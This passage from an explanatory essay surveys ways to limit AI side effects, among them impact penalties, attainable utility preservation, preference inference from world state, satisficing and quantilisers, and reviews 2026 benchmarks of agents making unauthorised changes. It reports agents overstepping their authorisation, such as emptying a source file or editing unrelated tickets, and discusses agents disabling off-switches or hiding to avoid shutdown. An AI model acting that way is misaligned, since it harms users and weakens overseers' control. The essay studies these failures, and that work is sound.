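round the vase: 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

The robot walks round, as it would for any β above about 0.21. If an omelette is worth 1 and breaking the eggs makes a similar share of states unreachable, the other robot still cooks when β is below about 2.

An older measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no greater than for breaking one. Relative reachability improves on this by penalising every breakage, but the added penalty shrinks each time. If we ignore where the robot is standing, each broken vase halves the number of arrangements it can still bring about. The first vase therefore adds a penalty of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the tenth about 1/1,000. A robot that gains 0.1 for each vase it breaks would gain 2 by breaking 20, for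 a total penalty of just under 1.

### Disturbed compared with what?

Using the state of the world when the agent starts work as the baseline is the obvious choice, but it can make the agent interfere with what other people do. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot penalised for making the starting state unreachable takes the dish off the belt. A factory machine with the same penalty might stop villagers from gathering firewood in the forest.

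*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tested a cruder penalty, on any departure from the features of the initial state. In a simulated room where a toy train was going round a track, the robot immediately stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays in the same place.

Designers can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The robot then has no reason to save the sushi, which the customer would have eaten anyway. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase that will otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. The robot takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward. Because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, the robot is then penalised for as long as the vase stays whole, so it puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a machine rewarded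 for putting out a forest fire could reduce its penalty by relighting it.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both faults. The agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change. The comparison has to include later effects, because putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end.

### Keeping other goals within reach

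Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalise the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their agent has its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

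Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve from then on if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. In the vase room, three auxiliary goals might look like this:

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable if the robot waits | Attainable if it breaks the vase |
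|---|---|---|
| A whole vase in the room | 10 | 0 |
| Standing by the window | 8 | 8 |
| Shards on the floor | 2 | 3 |

The penalty is 10 + 0 + 1 = 11 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the scaled penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.37. Taking the shortest path gains the robot only 0.1, so it goes around the vase.

The gain in shards counts against the robot too. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that expects someone to switch it off could otherwise hide in the factory without penalty, since hiding improves its prospects for every goal. Penalising gains also discourages stockpiling resources, which would help with most auxiliary goals.

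The auxiliary goals need not include anything people care about. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random and tested the agents in small grid worlds with crates, vases and an off-switch. In one test, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from permanently pushing a crate into a corner. They infer that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others.

The simplest version of the agent failed the off-switch test. Staying on was worth 250 on the measure used, but the penalty for disabling the switch was only 1, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step. Looking several steps ahead makes the penalty much larger. When the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero.

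The choice of λ also limits the penalty for destruction. An action that leaves the machine unable to pursue any of its auxiliary goals makes the penalty equal to the scale, so it reduces the machine's reward by λ and no more. If the machine received one point per million paperclips, clearing the forest would bring in 19 points, and a λ of 0.67 would not protect any of the trees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, and obtains formal guarantees on how often violations occur, though somebody still has to define a violation.

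Even a well-chosen weight protects the machine's abilities rather than the things themselves. If the machine could hatch new owls from stored eggs, it could kill the owls now living in a forest and lose little of its ability to fill that forest with owls. The same applies to the rare trees whose chemistry the machine could record.

### Reading wishes from the state of the world

These penalties discourage changes that people want as well as changes they don't. Shah and colleagues try to tell the two apart by treating the present state of the world as evidence of what people want. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains the idea with a house of cards. Someone who enters a room and sees one knows not to knock it over, even if they have never seen one before, because somebody must have built it and wouldn't have gone to that trouble without caring about the result.

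A robot can reason in the same way about Alice, who lives in the room with the vase. For each set of wishes θ that she might have, it adds up the probabilities of every past that would have led to the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | θ)

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 30% chance of breaking it each time, and if she did, a 1% chance. The chance that the vase would still be whole is then

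0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 if she doesn't care

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if she does

A robot that began with even odds should now be about 97% sure that she cares. It can infer almost nothing about the carpet by the same reasoning, because the carpet would look the same either way.

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the robot with this method went round both the vase and the toy train. It also did things that penalties for change prevent. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples, and picked more, though its stated reward was zero. When the train needed a new battery, the robot supplied one. Robots penalised for change treated using up the battery as a side effect, so they let the train stop unless the stated reward mentioned it.

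The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have been whole whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her wishes. The robot gave the vase a weight near zero and walked through it. In the example above, a robot that allowed for both possibilities would have done better. If a broken vase mattered as much to Alice as reaching the door, a 50% chance that she cared would give an expected loss of 0.5, compared with a saving of 0.1.

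A forest beside a village with axes and cold winters is therefore good evidence that the villagers want a forest, but a forest that nobody could reach is no evidence of what people want, even if they would be horrified to lose it. The robot also needs to know how the world works, or it might conclude that Alice caused the weather. Shah and colleagues supplied this knowledge by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of it with learned models, and its agent reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

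This works only for an agent that aims to do what Alice wants and is unsure what that is. A paperclip maximiser could run the same calculation, conclude with 97% confidence that the villagers love their forest, and use that to predict where they will put up barricades.

### Settling for enough

Designers could also keep the objective and build an agent that doesn't maximise it. Herbert Simon coined "satisfice" in 1956 to mean seeking an adequate result instead of the best one. *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026), a mathematics paper that borrows the idea, gives the usual reason for satisficing, that aiming for the best can waste time, energy and resources.

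Suppose a factory machine accepts any plan expected to make at least 100 million clips. Keeping the forest makes exactly 100 million, and clearing it and fitting the air filter makes 119 million, so both plans are adequate. If the machine adopts the first adequate plan it finds, the forest's survival depends on the order in which it searches. If the target were 110 million, keeping the forest would no longer be adequate.

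A satisficer doesn't need to take extreme actions, but nothing in its goal rules them out. It might build a second machine that maximises paperclips, since that would certainly meet the target. Making the target part of the objective doesn't help much. An agent that values "at least 100 million clips" at 1 and anything less at 0 maximises its chance of reaching the target. Like the machine that should make exactly 15 widgets, it can nearly always use more resources to make failure a little less likely. If people might switch it off before it finished, it would also have a reason to stop them.

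### Choosing at random from the good plans

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an optimiser that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a quantiliser as an agent that starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take in its place. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

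Suppose human managers might draw up any of 1,000 equally likely plans for the factory. Of these, 999 have outputs spread evenly between 80 and 120 million clips. The last plan makes far more clips than any other by poisoning the valley, which the objective does not mention.

| Fraction q | Chance of poisoning the valley | Average output of the other plans it might pick |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 million |
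| 10% | 1% | 118 million |
| 1% | 10% | 119.8 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | none left |

Narrowing the quantiliser's choice from all actions to the top 10% gains 18 million clips. Narrowing it further to the top 1% gains fewer than 2 million more and makes the disaster ten times as likely. At the top 0.1%, the quantiliser is a maximiser.

A quantiliser keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution, which makes each surviving plan at most 1/q times as likely. The average harm from anything the objective leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be with a plan drawn from the base distribution, even if nobody knows what that harm is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

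Cross and colleagues argue from their results on faulty proxies that optimisation should be limited, for example by using quantilisers. In their railway example, which has 20 switches and over a million settings, a maximiser always picks the one setting that its proxy wrongly ranks first, and this causes a crash. A quantiliser that picks at random from the proxy's top 1% of settings picks that setting about once in 10,500 tries.

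The protection is much weaker against harm that people do routinely. Suppose 30% of the managers' plans clear the forest, and those are the most productive ones. A quantiliser with q at 10% picks only from those plans, so it always clears the forest. The bound allows this, since 0.3 divided by 0.1 is more than 1. *When to use quantilization* makes explicit the required assumption that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but not mistakes that the teacher often makes. An objective that omits forests fits this assumption poorly, because people have cleared a great many of them.

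Repetition also weakens the protection. A quantiliser with a 1% chance of disaster per decision has a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions.

### Whether capable agents have to be optimisers

Designers might not be able to keep an agent from maximising. According to coherence arguments, a sufficiently capable agent would maximise expected utility, because an agent that does not is open to needless losses. For example, a driver with circular preferences among three cities would keep travelling between them forever. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument and rejects it.

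It rests on a theorem about four axioms. An agent has to be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it has to prefer A to C (transitivity). It has to accept a small enough risk of something worse for the sake of something better (continuity). And its preference between two prospects has to stay the same when each is mixed with an equal chance of a third (independence). Any agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument then needs three premises:

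| Premise | Bales's objection |
|---|---|
| A series of trades can lead any agent that breaks an axiom into a certain loss | Nobody has shown this for continuity |
| Advanced AI will not be open to such trades | Complete immunity probably costs more than it is worth |
| Knowing that an AI acts like an optimiser helps to predict what it will do | Any behaviour at all fits the description |

An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't face a certain loss. An agent that refused to take even a tiny risk of destroying a forest could break continuity in the same way. It would not be an expected utility maximiser, but no known series of trades would ruin it for that reason.

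On the second premise, Bales points to company boards. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X, so the board's majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote this way in ruthless markets. Exploiting such a cycle requires someone who knows about it, wants to use it and has the right things to trade. A swindler would usually find it easier to lie. Perfect consistency also takes computing power that an AI could use for something else, such as understanding the stock market.

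Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that pressure to be competent pushes AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face. That seems right, and it may be enough for the forest to be lost, because a machine that came close to maximising only in routine decisions about land and output would still clear the trees.

The objection to the third premise matters more here. A creature that guards every forest it finds maximises a utility function that rewards guarding forests, just as one that walks in circles maximises a utility function that rewards walking in circles. So even a successful coherence argument would not show that an agent's objective leaves forests out. Bales suggests that asking what goals an AI is likely to develop may be more useful than looking for the right formal model of its decisions.

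According to an argument published online in 2026, trained AI agents have goals that depend on context, so describing them requires a utility function U(s, c), where c is the situation in which the agent evaluates state s. Such functions far outnumber fixed ones. If there are three states, each worth 0 or 1, there are 8 fixed utility functions. With two contexts there are 64, and only 8 of them ignore the context. Training rewards good performance in the situations it covers but does not determine the agent's goals in other situations. An agent might therefore collect money to make paperclips, then pursue a different goal in new surroundings. That would greatly weaken predictions that it will gather resources for centuries.

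Counting functions does not show how often training produces each kind, which is the weakness Thorstad found in counting reassigned rewards. But the argument doesn't depend on the count. Human goals change with context, and language models can take on very different roles in different conversations, so a fixed objective is a substantial assumption. Dropping it makes long-term plans harder to predict but does less to protect the forest, because a machine that pursues paperclips only in some contexts can still clear many trees.

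### Side effects that nobody requested

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents disturb things their instructions leave out. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the agent's actions with the list. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

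More than half of the runs with violations came from ambiguous requests. A user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The models were told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. Guessing does not complete the user's task any better, so it looks more like poor judgement than indifferent optimisation. On tasks with a clear request, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. In one type of mistake, the agent answered a customer's email and also commented on a linked internal ticket. Violations were about twice as common when the item the agent had to change belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in other tools. The study measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, and some of the extra changes may have been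 welcome.

To test for actual damage, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, had AI models make small, innocent-looking changes to coding tasks until an agent completed the task and also did some specified harm, such as deleting an unrelated file. From 1,046 such cases, they kept the 150 that AI judges rated best and ran them on four stronger agents that had not been used in the search. On average, these agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. They completed the task and did the specified harm in 58.2% of cases, and completed it without that harm in 37.0%.

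Because Chen and colleagues selected tasks for causing harm, those percentages don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use. The individual cases are more informative. In one, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if someone ran it twice. The agent's script emptied the source file after copying it. This met both requirements, but the user had never asked for the source file to change.

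An optimiser indifferent to the first file could have done that, because an empty file has nothing left to copy. It could equally have had the script check whether the text was already there. The case therefore shows how something a request does not mention can get in the way of that request, but not whether the agent was indifferent to it or failed to notice the damage.

### Models that drop one of their objectives

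Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models neglect things that their instructions do mention. They had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, control simple simulations, with ten 100-step trials of each simulation per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100 while both drifted at random. In another, it divided up to ten units a step between two stocks, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance. After every step, the model saw a separate score for each objective.

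Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to keep steady. With two, they often did well at first and then failed in a systematic way. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second, which ended 227 above target. In another, it added more and more until the second quantity was almost 11,000 above target. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units to divide between two stocks at each step, and from step 11 it gave all ten to the first. That stock finished at 1,076 and the other at 154. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results but didn't prevent the failures.

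At the last step, Claude 3.5 Haiku added ten units to the large stock for a reward of about 0.9, when adding them to the small stock would have earned about 6.3 and also reduced the penalty for imbalance. An optimiser would have chosen the small stock, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the behaviour to a runaway optimiser's and the final numbers do look similar. They suggest, as one explanation, that the models copied their own recent actions instead of responding to the scores. If so, an agent can neglect something it has clear instructions to look after without gaining anything from the neglect. The paper reports no overall failure rates, and both models are now old.
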